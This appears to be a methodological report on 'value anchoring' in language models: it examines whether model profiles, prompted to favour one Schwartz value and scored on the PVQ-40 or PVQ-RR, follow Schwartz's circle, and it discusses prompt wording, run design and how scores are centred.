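# Value anchoring in language models: do prompted value profiles follow Schwartz's circle?

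## Schwartz's circle of values and what it predicts for an anchored model

Value anchoring is a way of prompting a large language model to answer as a person who puts one value above the others. For example, an experimenter tells the model to answer as someone who prizes power, then gives it a psychological questionnaire that covers all the basic values, including power. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and named it. The method is unrelated to the "anchoring bias" that psychologists study in human judgement.

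A high score for power is no surprise, since the instruction all but requires it. The rest of the questionnaire is more informative. The instruction doesn't mention tradition, pleasure or the natural environment, but the model's scores for them may also change. This report calls a change in the score of any value the instruction doesn't mention "spillover". To judge whether spillover makes sense, an experimenter needs to know beforehand which values should rise together and which should fall. Studies of value anchoring take these expectations from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who proposed in 1992 that human values form a circle.

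### The ten values and their order

Schwartz treats values as broad goals that guide people across many situations and that each person ranks by importance. *Basic Human Values* derives ten of them from people's bodily needs, their need to coordinate with one another, and their groups' need to survive. Conformity, for instance, is needed because a group cannot hold together unless its members restrain impulses that would hurt others. The table lists the ten values in circular order, so universalism at the bottom is next to self-direction at the top. The last column shows a finer division from 2012.

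| Value | What someone who prizes it wants | Narrower values in the 2012 version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act for oneself | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge | Unchanged |
| Hedonism | Pleasure and enjoyment of the senses | Unchanged |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Unchanged |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face |
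| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and for society | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | To avoid upsetting others or breaking social rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | To keep up the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is close to | Dependability; caring |
| Universalism | Tolerance and fairness for all people, and care for nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

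Schwartz sorts the values into four higher-order groups. Openness to change contains self-direction and stimulation, and self-enhancement contains achievement and power. Conservation contains security, conformity and tradition, and self-transcendence contains benevolence and universalism. The groups form two opposing pairs on the circle. Openness to change, a readiness for new ideas and experiences, opposes conservation, which stresses order and self-restraint. Self-enhancement, the pursuit of one's own interests, opposes self-transcendence, which is concern for the interests of others.

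Schwartz argues that values oppose each other because people express them through actions, and a single action usually bears on several values at once. An employee who openly refuses an order from the boss, for example, serves self-direction and, because defiance is probably a little thrilling, stimulation, but violates conformity, which would require obeying. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) also uses defiance of authority as an illustration. Someone who often faces such choices and tends to settle them the same way will end up with priorities that lean toward one side of the circle.

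This is only a tendency. Schwartz (2022) points out in *Understanding values* that people pursue competing values, but through different acts at different times. A respondent who rates both independence and obedience highly is unusual but possible.

Schwartz also divides the circle into two halves, which match the two halves of the table. The five values from self-direction to power mainly concern how people express their own interests, while the five from security to universalism mainly concern how they relate to others. A respondent who understood only the difference between self-regarding and other-regarding people would therefore already get part of the circle right.

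The circle has two irregularities. The first is that tradition and conformity share a single wedge, because both ask people to subordinate themselves to expectations that others impose. Schwartz puts tradition on the outer edge of the wedge because it conflicts more strongly with the values on the opposite side of the circle. A list of the ten values has to put one of the two first, so the "step" from conformity to tradition comes partly from putting the values in a list. The second is that hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement, and sits on the border between them. Schwartz and his co-authors note that it falls closer to openness in about two thirds of samples.

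Schwartz compares the circle to the colour wheel, where one hue shades into the next, so dividing it into ten values is a matter of convenience. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided it into nineteen values instead. They looked for definitions that combined separate goals, then checked their candidates against maps of value correlations from 344 samples in 83 countries. Security was an obvious candidate for splitting, since it covers both one's own safety and the stability of society. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that they cite, concern for societal security strongly predicted a belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal security did not predict it.

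Two of the nineteen are new border values. Face, the wish to protect one's public image, lies between power and security, and humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence. Tradition moves to the other side of conformity from its place in the ten-value list, and now comes between societal security and conformity to rules, though the proposers of this order thought a position on the outer edge equally plausible. Choosing nineteen values over ten therefore changes the order slightly as well as making it finer. Studies of language models use both versions. Rozen and colleagues work with nineteen values, while Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, work with ten.

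### The human evidence

Support for the circle comes mostly from correlations between questionnaire answers. If two values are compatible, people who rate one highly should tend to rate the other highly too. Researchers compute the correlation for every pair of values and apply multidimensional scaling, which draws a flat map on which highly correlated values lie close together. Then they check whether the values appear on the map in the predicted order. According to *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), Schwartz's original 1992 work drew on 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries.

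The largest test of the nineteen-value version is *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022). It pooled answers from 53,472 people to the PVQ-RR, a questionnaire in which respondents rate how much they resemble people in short descriptions. On the combined map, which weighted the 49 groups equally, all nineteen values appeared in the theorized order. Individual groups fit slightly less well. All 49 matched the combined map along its first dimension, but 40 met the study's cutoff along the second, and three (Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines) clearly failed to match on it. Most of the samples were convenience samples, so the study is strong evidence for the order of values across very different groups but weaker evidence about any one country.

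Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) found weaker support for the circle in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*. They sorted 318 correlation matrices for the ten values, covering 251,239 people, into eight clusters of similar matrices. They then fitted a mathematical model of a circle to each cluster, partly because multidimensional scaling has a known bias toward circular maps. Three clusters fitted well and two clearly failed. In both failures, the values formed two groups, openness with self-enhancement and conservation with self-transcendence, which is again the split between self and others. Even in the three clusters that fitted well, opposing values were at most weakly negatively correlated, with the lowest estimated correlation between −0.20 and 0.04. Steinmetz and colleagues attribute some of this to response styles, such as a habit of agreeing with everything, which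 push all correlations upward.

These findings describe patterns across people, but an anchored model produces one profile at a time. A circle in a population's correlations does not guarantee that any single person's priorities are arranged that way. *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* (2017) examines this question with a method that places persons and values on the same map. Its five samples included the general public in Britain and the United States and students in Britain and Iran. Clear circles appeared in every sample, and the map represented most individuals well. This is reasonable support for expecting a circular pattern in a single profile, at least for most people.

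### From the circle to a prediction

Circular distance is the number of steps between two values along the shorter way round the circle. If the ten values are numbered from 0 (self-direction) to 9 (universalism), the distance between values i and j is the smaller of |i − j| and 10 − |i − j|. Self-direction and universalism are therefore one step apart, and no two values are more than five steps apart. With nineteen values, the maximum is nine steps. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) use this measure to help software detect values in text, and they point out that no value in the nineteen-value version has an exact opposite because nineteen is odd.

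Schwartz's overview predicts how the ten values relate to attitudes and behaviours outside the questionnaire, such as voting. If one value has the most positive correlation with an attitude or behaviour and another has the most negative, the correlations should decline step by step along both arcs of the circle between them. For example, if voting for a left-leaning party correlates most positively with universalism and most negatively with security, the correlations for benevolence, tradition and conformity should fall between the two, in that order. In value anchoring, the instruction takes the place of the vote, so the anchored value should score highest and the other nine should fall steadily with their distance from it.

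To get numbers out of this, one more assumption is needed, namely that the ten values are evenly spaced. Each step is then 36 degrees, and the predicted score of a value d steps from the anchor is

cos(36° × d).

The cosine follows from treating each value as a direction in a plane. If an instruction shifts the model's answers toward power, every other value's score should shift in proportion to the overlap between its direction and power's, which is the cosine of the angle between them. For a model anchored on power, the prediction is as follows:

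| Distance from power | Predicted relative score | Values at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Power |
| 1 | 0.81 | Achievement, security |
| 2 | 0.31 | Hedonism, conformity |
| 3 | −0.31 | Stimulation, tradition |
| 4 | −0.81 | Self-direction, benevolence |
| 5 | −1 | Universalism |

Scores are measured in units of the rise in power, so −1 means that universalism falls as far below the respondent's average as power rises above it. The ten predicted scores add up to zero, so they describe priorities relative to that average, not the raw answers on the questionnaire's scale of 1 to 6. The decline is gentle next to the anchor (0.19), steepest between the second and third steps (0.62), and gentle again near the opposite point. Achievement and security should therefore end up not far below power, even though the instruction mentions neither.

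That universalism comes last is encouraging, because Schwartz names power against universalism as a conflict that people nearly everywhere experience.

The circle implies a weak prediction and a much stronger one. The weak prediction is that neighbours score above opposites. If a model is anchored on power, achievement and security should score higher than benevolence and universalism. A model could meet this prediction with only a fairly crude picture of a power-hungry person. The strong prediction is that scores decline smoothly and symmetrically, so that each further step from the anchor lowers the score and values equally far from it on either side score alike. This is much harder to meet, because hedonism would have to match conformity, and stimulation would have to match tradition, although a pleasure-seeker and a rule-follower have little in common apart from being equally far from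 power.

Human data support something close to the strong form, but not everywhere. *Detecting sinusoidal patterns from circumplex models of psychological constructs* (Hanel, Zacharopoulos and colleagues, 2017) presents an index of how well a set of correlations follows a sine wave, which has the same shape as the cosine. In data from the European Social Survey, a large cross-national poll, Schwartz's values followed a sine wave adequately to very well for two thirds of the survey's variables. It would be odd to hold a language model to a stricter standard than human data meet.

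The strong prediction also goes beyond what Schwartz claims. Schwartz and Cieciuch state that the theory fixes only the order of the values, even though diagrams show them equally spaced. Schwartz and colleagues warned in 2012 that two values drawn opposite each other need not be the pair in sharpest conflict. Even the order varies in places, since universalism and benevolence swapped positions in about half of the samples that answered an older version of the portrait questionnaire. A model anchored on power that lowers its rating of benevolence more than that of universalism has therefore hardly failed to follow the circle.

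Treating the shared wedge of tradition and conformity as one position makes a bigger difference. The circle then has nine positions 40 degrees apart, and tradition is two steps from power. Under a power anchor, tradition's predicted score rises from −0.31, slightly below average, to 0.17, slightly above, while self-direction and universalism are both predicted to score −0.94. A researcher who finds that tradition doesn't fit the prediction in a power-anchored profile should check where the prediction places tradition before attributing the mismatch to the model.

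So a failure of the weak prediction would be evidence that a model's value profile does not follow the circle. A lopsided curve is much harder to interpret, since it could come from the model or the assumption of equal spacing.

Rozen and colleagues use the test to find out whether a model can keep up one coherent persona through a whole questionnaire, since a real person who puts power over others first is unlikely to rate benevolence just as highly. The test also matters to anyone trying to change a model's values. *Steering Geometry* (2026) argues that checking only the target value cannot show whether the change also raised compatible values or lowered opposing ones.

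## Setting up the experiment: the instruction, the questionnaire and the repeats

To run a value-anchoring experiment, a researcher writes an instruction for each value, follows it with a questionnaire, and repeats the run often enough to tell a pattern from noise. Researchers have made different choices at each step, and some of these choices limit what their results can show.

### Wording the instruction

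Rozen and colleagues give the model the questionnaire's usual instructions, which are to rate from 1 to 6 how much each described person is like it, without giving reasons. As an anchor, they add the sentence "Answer as a person that is [value]", filling in a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws". Yehudai and colleagues use a longer anchor and put it before the questionnaire. Their power anchor opens "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and then mentions status, prestige, and control over people and resources. They based their value definitions on a 1995 paper by Schwartz and the psychologist Lilach Sagiv.

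These wordings differ in meaning. A person might obey all rules and laws out of habit, or to avoid fines, without caring much about obedience. Someone who "greatly values" conformity gives it priority, and Schwartz's theory is about priorities, so the longer wording fits the theory better. However, it also reveals that the topic is values. Schwartz's portrait questionnaires measure values without using the word "values", partly because, as Schwartz and Cieciuch explain, people may never have put their values into words.

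The phrases don't always fit the shorter wording grammatically. For one kind of self-direction, the instruction becomes "Answer as a person that is developing your own original ideas and opinions". A capable model will probably interpret this correctly, but a small one might not, and the phrases are easy to rewrite in the third person.

Definitions also differ in length and detail. In Yehudai and colleagues' prompts, the sentence defining achievement has 11 words. The one defining benevolence has 26, and lists being helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal and responsible. If a benevolence anchor moves other scores more than an achievement anchor does, the longer definition could be the reason.

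Yehudai and colleagues also tried prompts that contain only the name of the value. They report that a name can steer a model but produces the expected pattern of compatible and opposing values less consistently. This is a reason to include a definition, but not a very strong one, because they tested the prompts on yes-or-no statements about opinions and behaviour, such as whether the model likes following sports teams, rather than on a values questionnaire. They also merged the ten values into Schwartz's four higher-order groups and presented the results for four models as heatmaps, without a single number for how much the definition helps.

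Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, varied the wording of the instruction. They placed a short profile, such as "You value Stimulation" followed by a definition, in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. They took five templates from earlier studies, used the language model GPT-4o-mini to write 100 variations of each, and drew one of the 500 prompts at random for every query. They aimed to find where models represent values internally, not to give anchored models a questionnaire, but their method addresses a weakness in the other two designs. With only one wording per value, a researcher can't separate the effect of the value from the effect of the wording.

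It isn't clear how serious this weakness is. Rozen and colleagues write that minor changes of wording gave consistent patterns in their initial tests, but they report no figures. Yehudai and colleagues list the exact wording of their value prompts as a limitation and think it may matter substantially. Testing three or four wordings per value would settle this for any given model, with little extra work.

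### Why the phrases come from a different questionnaire

Rozen and colleagues measured values with the PVQ-RR but took their anchor phrases from another instrument, the Best-Worst Refined Values scale. These phrases refer to the same values without repeating the questionnaire's items. If the instruction had used sentences from the PVQ-RR, high ratings for those items would have shown only that the model can match text.

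Lee, Sneddon and colleagues (2019), in *Testing and extending Schwartz refined value theory using a best-worst scaling approach*, introduced a best-worst scale for Schwartz's refined values as an alternative to ratings. According to Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, respondents see 21 sets of five short phrases and pick the most and least important in each set. The scale needs one short phrase for each value, so it also provides a ready-made list of anchors.

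The phrases have also been tested on people, unlike phrases a researcher might invent for the experiment. Lee and colleagues ran three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 people, and found support for the nineteen-value theory. In the third, they compared the scale with the PVQ-RR and with people's behaviour, and found that the values on one instrument correspond to the same values on the other. The phrase for humility should therefore point a model toward roughly what the PVQ-RR measures as humility. The list also has a twentieth phrase, for animal welfare, which Lee and colleagues proposed as an additional value. The PVQ-RR has no score for it, so it isn't useful as an anchor in a test of the circle.

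Borrowing phrases prevents literal repetition but not paraphrase. The anchor for interpersonal conformity is about making sure "you never upset or annoy others". *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) quotes a conformity item about a person to whom it is important "never to annoy anyone". A model could rate the item highly because it resembles the anchor, which is one of the rival explanations for any result.

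### Two errors in the printed materials

Rozen and colleagues print their anchor phrases in an appendix, where two of them appear to have each other's labels. The phrase under power-dominance is about "the power that money and possessions can bring", and the one under power-resources is about "the authority to get others to do what you want". Schwartz defines power-dominance as control over people, and power-resources as control over material and social resources. The mistake may exist only in the appendix, or the models may also have received the phrases under the wrong labels. Rozen and colleagues' released code should show which happened, and Lee and colleagues' original list should show where the mistake began. Anyone who reuses the appendix should swap the two phrases.

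If the swap did reach the experiment, its effect would depend on the analysis. It would not change a value map, because the map depends only on how questionnaire scores correlate across runs, and those correlations don't involve the anchor labels.

The anchored score curve would change a little. To draw this curve, a researcher lines up the value scores by their position relative to the anchored value and averages them over all anchors. Dominance and resources are next to each other on the circle, so the swap would shift one anchor's scores by one step in one direction and the other anchor's scores by one step in the opposite direction. Suppose that scores follow the cosine pattern, with nineteen evenly spaced values about 19 degrees apart. The average of the two shifted curves is then the correct curve multiplied by cos 19°, or about 0.95. Averaged with the 17 correct anchors, the whole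 curve shrinks by a factor of

(17 + 2 × 0.95) / 19 ≈ 0.99.

That loss is too small to notice. It would be greater if the anchored value were far above its neighbours, because two of the nineteen peaks would then be in the wrong place and the average peak would lose about a sixth of its lead.

The swap would be more misleading for anyone who looks at individual anchors. The profile labelled "power-dominance" would describe a person who wants money. A test of whether the anchored value scores highest could count two failures even though the model had followed the instruction.

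The second error is in the questionnaire. Rozen and colleagues list three items for power-dominance as an example of how three items measure one value. One describes a man who wants recognition for his abilities and admiration for his actions, which is closer to Schwartz's definition of achievement. None of the three begins by stating what is important to the person, although Schwartz describes every PVQ-RR item as a single sentence of that kind. These items may only be loose paraphrases for the reader's benefit. But a paraphrased item can measure a different value from the original, so it is worth checking the text given to the model against the official version, line by line.

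### PVQ-40 or PVQ-RR

The PVQ-40 is the older of the two questionnaires and has the same portrait format as the PVQ-RR. Schwartz compares them on several criteria.

| | PVQ-40 | PVQ-RR |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 40 | 57 |
| Values | 10 | 19, which also give scores for the original 10 |
| Items per value | 3 to 6 | 3 for each of the 19 |
| Sentences per item | 2 | 1 |
| A benevolence item | It is very important to him to help the people around him, and he wants to care for their well-being | It is important to him to take care of people close to him |
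| Average reliability | 0.64 | 0.77 for 10 values, 0.72 for 19 |
| Human samples in which all values were distinct | 44% | 80% for 10 values, 65% for 19 |

Reliability here is Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers to items for the same value agree more closely. The last row gives the share of samples in which researchers could tell all the values apart on a multidimensional scaling map. The PVQ-RR does better on both measures. Schwartz cautions that sample size affects how well the values separate, but sample size is unlikely to explain the gap because most samples for both questionnaires had between 150 and 300 respondents.

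One weakness of the PVQ-40 is its two-sentence items. The last item, reprinted in Carepatron's *Portrait Values Questionnaire*, describes a man who wants to fit into nature and believes people should not change it. A respondent could share the wish and reject the belief, but has to give a single rating. Schwartz avoided this problem in the PVQ-RR by removing the second sentence.

The questionnaire also measures some values with more items than others. In the scoring key that Carepatron, a health-software company, reprints, universalism has six items and security five, while power, hedonism and stimulation have three each. If a model gives one answer that is three points too high, its power score rises by a full point, but its universalism score rises by half a point. Scores for power, hedonism and stimulation will therefore be noisier, and a researcher could mistake the noise for a departure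 from the circle.

The PVQ-40 needs fewer answers per run than the PVQ-RR, and ten anchors instead of nineteen. Yehudai and colleagues chose the PVQ-40, and Han and colleagues used both questionnaires. The PVQ-40 is probably good enough for a first look at a new model. I would favour the PVQ-RR for testing the circle itself, since a researcher can score it for either ten values or nineteen.

Both questionnaires use a six-point scale with two negative points, "not like me at all" and "not like me", and four positive ones, from "a little like me" to "very much like me". Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that people tend to consider values desirable, so a questionnaire needs finer distinctions on the positive side. A rating of 3 means mild similarity, but the instruction that Rozen and colleagues quote names only the two ends of the scale, so a model could reasonably treat 3 as mild dissimilarity.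 Han and colleagues had their models answer with the verbal labels instead of numbers. Listing all six labels in the prompt would also keep the model's scale the same as the human one.

The scale also limits spillover. A value that already gets a 6 without any anchor can't rise, and one that gets a 2 can fall by only one point.

Human respondents receive a version of the questionnaire that matches their gender, so that "he" or "she" doesn't affect the comparison. A model has no gender, and a value anchor doesn't give it one. Rozen and colleagues assigned gender-specific versions according to the experimental condition, but they do not explain how this applied to the value anchors. The simplest solution is to run both versions equally often. If their scores differ much, the model is reacting to the pronoun as well as to the value.

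The items can also be worded gender-neutrally. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* describes how the European Social Survey revised its values scale so that every item begins "It is important to this person". This wording suits a language model well, but it makes the comparison with Schwartz and Cieciuch's large data set slightly less direct, because the people in that data set did not answer neutral items.

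### All items at once or one at a time

Rozen and colleagues put all 57 items into one prompt. This resembles the way people fill in the form and takes one model call per run instead of 57. It also suits a test of whether one persona holds throughout. But the model's input for each answer includes all the items and its earlier answers, so it can make later answers agree with earlier ones.

To see whether this matters, Rozen and colleagues also presented the items in sequence to Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, using only these two models because sequential prompting costs more on commercial ones. They measured map disparity, the squared distance left between a model's value map and the human one after the two are fitted together, so lower is better. With anchored prompts at temperature 0, disparity stayed at 0.18 for the 8B model and rose from 0.10 to 0.14 for the 70B model. Results changed much more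 when the prompt gave the model only a person's name to answer as. At temperature 0.7, disparity for these prompts fell from 0.57 to 0.37 for the 8B model and rose from 0.44 to 0.69 for the 70B model.

This suggests that anchored results don't depend much on how a researcher presents the items. Rozen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods in how closely the models' ranking of values matched the human ranking, but with only nineteen values in the ranking, their test could detect only a very large difference. If one method gave a rank correlation of 0.75 with human data, the other would have to reach about 0.93 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level on Fisher's z, the test they used.

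With sequential prompting, six of the eight disparities are the same to two decimal places at temperatures 0 and 0.7, compared with three of eight when the model received all items at once. Randomness may matter less when a model produces one number at a time, but a copying mistake would produce the same pattern.

Presenting items one at a time does not make the answers independent if earlier answers remain in the conversation, and Rozen and colleagues do not specify whether they remained. A stricter test would start a new conversation for every item and repeat the anchor each time. With nineteen anchors, two gender versions and 57 items, that comes to 2,166 short calls at temperature 0. If the circular pattern still appeared, the model's tendency to agree with its earlier answers could not be the cause.

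### Temperature and the number of runs

Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. At 0 the model picks the most probable continuation, so the same prompt should give the same answers, apart from small technical irregularities. At 0.7 the answers vary. Rozen and colleagues ran each type of prompt 300 times at both settings, while Yehudai and colleagues used only 0.7 and ran each prompt 100 times.

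Twenty anchor phrases and two gender versions make 40 distinct prompts. At temperature 0, 300 runs produce about 40 different answer sheets, each repeated seven or eight times, so the runs are not equivalent to 300 respondents. Rozen and colleagues do not report how they divided the runs among the phrases. An even split would give each of twenty phrases 15 runs, or each of nineteen phrases a little under 16.

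The conditions they compare therefore differ in more than the instruction. Their prompts with names used 300 combinations of title and surname, so that condition has up to 300 distinct answer sheets, compared with about 40 for value anchoring. The basic prompt has no persona, so it has at most two, one for each gender version. A correlation calculated from two distinct answer sheets can only be +1, −1 or undefined. Any value map for the basic prompt at temperature 0 must come from small irregularities between runs, so it deserves little weight as a baseline.

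A standard formula from survey research shows how much repeated runs are worth. If a researcher makes n runs in total, with k runs for each distinct prompt, the effective number of independent runs for estimating an average score is

n / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between prompts and not from chance. At temperature 0, r is 1. The table applies the formula to 300 runs over 40 prompts, and to 1,000 runs over ten anchors, which is what Yehudai and colleagues' 100 repeats amount to.

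| Design | r = 1 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 runs, 40 distinct prompts | 40 | 44 | 71 |
| 1,000 runs, 10 distinct prompts | 10 | 11 | 20 |

For value anchoring, r is probably high. In all six models that Rozen and colleagues tested, the map disparity of anchored runs changed by at most 0.02 between the two temperatures, which suggests that chance adds little to the differences between anchors. Without an anchor, it changed by as much as 0.40, for Gemma 2 9B.

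The formula treats prompts as a sample from a larger set. The ten values are not a sample, since the theory has no others, but the wording used to prompt each value is one of many possible wordings. A hundred repeats show precisely how a model responds to one particular power prompt, but not whether a different sentence about power would lead to the same profile. For that question, the relevant sample size is the number of wordings per value, which is one in both studies.

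Repeats can also make a result look more certain than it is. Yehudai and colleagues drew 500 samples at random from their runs, calculated the correlation with human data, and did this 100 times (bootstrapping). They then used a t-test to check whether the average correlation differed from zero. The standard error in this test shrinks as the number of redraws grows, so almost any correlation above zero will be significant after enough redraws. Reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the correlations would be more informative, as would redrawing whole prompts instead of single runs.

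A better use of 300 runs is to vary the prompts. Nineteen values, four wordings for each, two gender versions and two random item orders give 304 distinct prompts. Running each once at temperature 0 takes almost the same compute as Rozen and colleagues' 300 runs, and it also shows how much the wording, the pronoun and the order each affect the answers.

### Runs that fail

Rozen and colleagues asked their models for scores only and could nearly always turn the output into a table. The exception was Gemma 2 27B at temperature 0, which gave no usable answers when the prompt described a person by age, gender, occupation and hobby. Such failures are easy to see. A skipped item can be harder to notice when a model answers all items at once, because every later answer is then matched to the wrong item. If the model has to write each item's number next to its answer, a program can detect the gap.

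A value that gets the same score in every run causes a different problem. Its standard deviation is zero, so its correlations with other values are undefined. This happened with Gemma 2 27B and the basic prompt at temperature 0, so Rozen and colleagues could not calculate a disparity for that case. It should be rare under anchoring, where scores should vary with the anchor. If a score stays fixed under all nineteen anchors, that is a finding about the model, and dropping the value without reporting it would hide that finding.

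Refusals are the hardest to deal with because they can take the form of valid numbers. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave the PVQ-40 to three chatbots without any anchor and looked at the reasoning behind their ratings. On an item about impressing others, DeepSeek R1 wrote "As an AI, I don't have personal goals", while Gemini 2.0 reinterpreted success as doing its job well and chose "a little like me". Both gave a number, although DeepSeek treated the item as a claim about people and Gemini treated it as a claim about software.

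In an anchored run, a model can also partly drop the persona and answer as itself, and an instruction to answer without explanation would hide this. One remedy is to ask for reasons in a small share of the runs and read them. Han and colleagues included a version of the PVQ-40 with free-form answers, which another model scored from 0 to 10. Such answers would also show when a model speaks as itself.

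Models may also refuse to adopt some values more often than others. A model with strict safety training might refuse to play a person who wants to dominate others but agree to play one who cares for friends. If a researcher discards the refusals and averages the rest, the self-enhancement side of the circle will rest on fewer runs, and perhaps milder ones. It is therefore better to count failures for each anchor than for the experiment as a whole.

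### Runs without an anchor

Spillover is a change in a score, so it has to be measured against the default profile, the value scores a model gives when the prompt names no value. Suppose a model always gives benevolence a 6 and power a 1, whatever the instruction. Under a benevolence anchor, its answers would seem to fit the circle, with the anchored value at the top and an opposing one at the bottom, although no score had changed. This is plausible, since all three chatbots Segerer tested rated benevolence and universalism highest without an anchor.

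Yehudai and colleagues included runs without a value prompt, mainly to represent people who have no single dominant value. These runs can also serve as a default profile, but they don't isolate the effect of the value, because an anchor both names a value and tells the model to answer as a person and not as an AI system. A second control with only the prompt "Answer as a person" separates the two effects.

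### Checklist

- Write at least three wordings for each value, similar in length, and check that none of them repeats an item from the questionnaire.
- Check every label and item against Schwartz's definitions and the official questionnaire, and save the exact text of each prompt.
- Use the PVQ-RR unless cost or comparison with earlier work favours the PVQ-40, and give the model all six labels of the scale.
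- Run the male and female versions equally often, and shuffle the order of the items.
- Start a new conversation for every run, and test a subset with a new conversation for every item.
- Run the same prompts with no anchor, and again with "Answer as a person" and no value.
- Report the number of distinct prompts next to the number of runs, and how the runs were divided among the anchors.
- Count unusable answers, refusals and scores that never vary, separately for each anchor.
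- Ask for reasons in some of the runs, and read them before trusting the numbers.

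## Scoring a profile and comparing it with the circle

An anchored run produces ratings from 1 to 6. Comparing them with the circle takes only simple arithmetic, but some of that arithmetic can make a model look as if it follows the circle when it doesn't. The examples below show how, using a toy model that scores ten values and gives each a 4.0 when there is no anchor. Most of the examples anchor power, whose neighbours are achievement and security and whose opposite is universalism.

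### From ratings to shifts

The first step is to average the item ratings for each value. For power, ratings of 6, 6 and 5 on its three PVQ-40 items give a score of 5.67. With so few items, a single run's score can only change in coarse steps, so a figure like 5.62 below is an average over many runs.

Human data may use a scale that runs the opposite way from the model's. In the 21-item version of the questionnaire that the European Social Survey uses, 1 means "very much like me" and 6 means "not like me at all", according to documentation from GESIS, a German social science institute. The usual numbering for models is the reverse, so these human ratings need flipping before the comparison.

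The next step, centring, subtracts the run's mean rating from every score. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, a study of whether talking to a chatbot changes people's values, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) justify this step by pointing out that someone who rates every item 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every item 3. Priorities also explain behaviour better than single scores do. In a chapter for the European Social Survey (2023), Schwartz gives the example of readiness to take up innovations such as the internet, which goes with high scores for stimulation, self-direction and hedonism and low scores for conformity, tradition and security. He attributes the choice to the trade-off between these two sets of values.

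The researcher then centres the default profile in the same way and subtracts it, leaving the shift that the anchor caused. The toy model's centred default is zero for every value, so this step changes nothing here, but a real model's default is rarely flat.

The last step is to sort the values by circular distance from the anchor. It is best to fix the order before looking at any results, because otherwise a researcher will be tempted to put tradition wherever it fits the results. GESIS notes that portrait questionnaires usually place conformity next to security and tradition next to benevolence, and this report uses that order.

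### Three toy profiles

Suppose the power anchor raises power from 4 to 6. The table shows three possible outcomes for the other nine values. Each cell gives the raw score, then the centred shift.

| Distance from power | Values | Anchor only | Anchor and neighbours | Full circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power | 6 (+1.8) | 6 (+1.6) | 6 (+2) |
| 1 | Achievement, security | 4 (−0.2) | 5 (+0.6) | 5.62 (+1.62) |
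| 2 | Hedonism, conformity | 4 (−0.2) | 4 (−0.4) | 4.62 (+0.62) |
| 3 | Stimulation, tradition | 4 (−0.2) | 4 (−0.4) | 3.38 (−0.62) |
| 4 | Self-direction, benevolence | 4 (−0.2) | 4 (−0.4) | 2.38 (−1.62) |
| 5 | Universalism | 4 (−0.2) | 4 (−0.4) | 2 (−2) |
| | Mean of the ten scores | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

In the anchor-only profile, the model raises its rating of power and leaves the other nine values unchanged, so there is no spillover. But the higher power rating lifts the mean from 4.0 to 4.2, and centring subtracts that extra 0.2 from all ten values. Universalism therefore seems to fall, although the model gave it the same rating as before.

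The profile with raised neighbours is more misleading. Its centred shifts are high at the anchor, moderately high next to it and negative further away, much as the circle predicts. A researcher who saw only these numbers might report that a power anchor lowers benevolence and universalism, although neither has moved. One clue is that the shift is −0.4 at every distance from two to five. If the model were lowering the opposing values, the shifts should become more negative towards universalism.

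In the full-circle profile, rises and falls cancel, so the mean stays at 4.0 and the centred shifts equal the raw ones. This is the only profile in which the raw scores of the opposing values fall.

### The case for and against centring

If the raw score of one of n values rises by h points and the others stay the same, every other centred score falls by h/n. A two-point rise lowers them by 0.2 with ten values and 0.11 with nineteen.

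The PVQ-40 has more items for some values than for others, and the scoring method that Carepatron reprints subtracts the mean of all 40 items. A two-point rise in power, which has three items, raises that mean by 0.15 and lowers the other values' centered scores by the same amount. The same rise in universalism, which has six items, lowers them by 0.30. A researcher could conclude that universalism suppresses the other values twice as strongly as power does, even though neither affects them. Subtracting the mean of the ten value scores removes this difference, but published human scores usually use the 40-item method, and comparisons with them must use the same method.

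Rahman and colleagues faced the same problem when they had 200 US adults fill in parts of the PVQ-RR before and after a task with a chatbot. They note that centred scores sum to about zero, so a rise in one automatically lowers the others. They therefore report the raw group averages and the change in each person's mean rating alongside the centred results.

Centring can reverse the sign of a correlation. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, analysed six samples, the largest with 54,673 people in 29 European countries. In that sample, people who rated security highly were slightly more likely to feel a sense of direction in life, with a correlation of 0.07. After centring, the correlation was −0.08. Both are tiny, but the sign changed because people's mean rating correlates with a sense of direction (0.22), and centring removes that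 mean.

Borg and Bardi suggest that a high mean rating may reflect both a habit of agreeing and how strongly values in general guide a person. They think it premature to discard the mean routinely, but leave open whether researchers should centre. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, argues by contrast that researchers rarely discuss the problems that arise without centring. In Rudnev's simulation, centring gave more accurate value scores under some assumptions about what the shared component of the ratings is.

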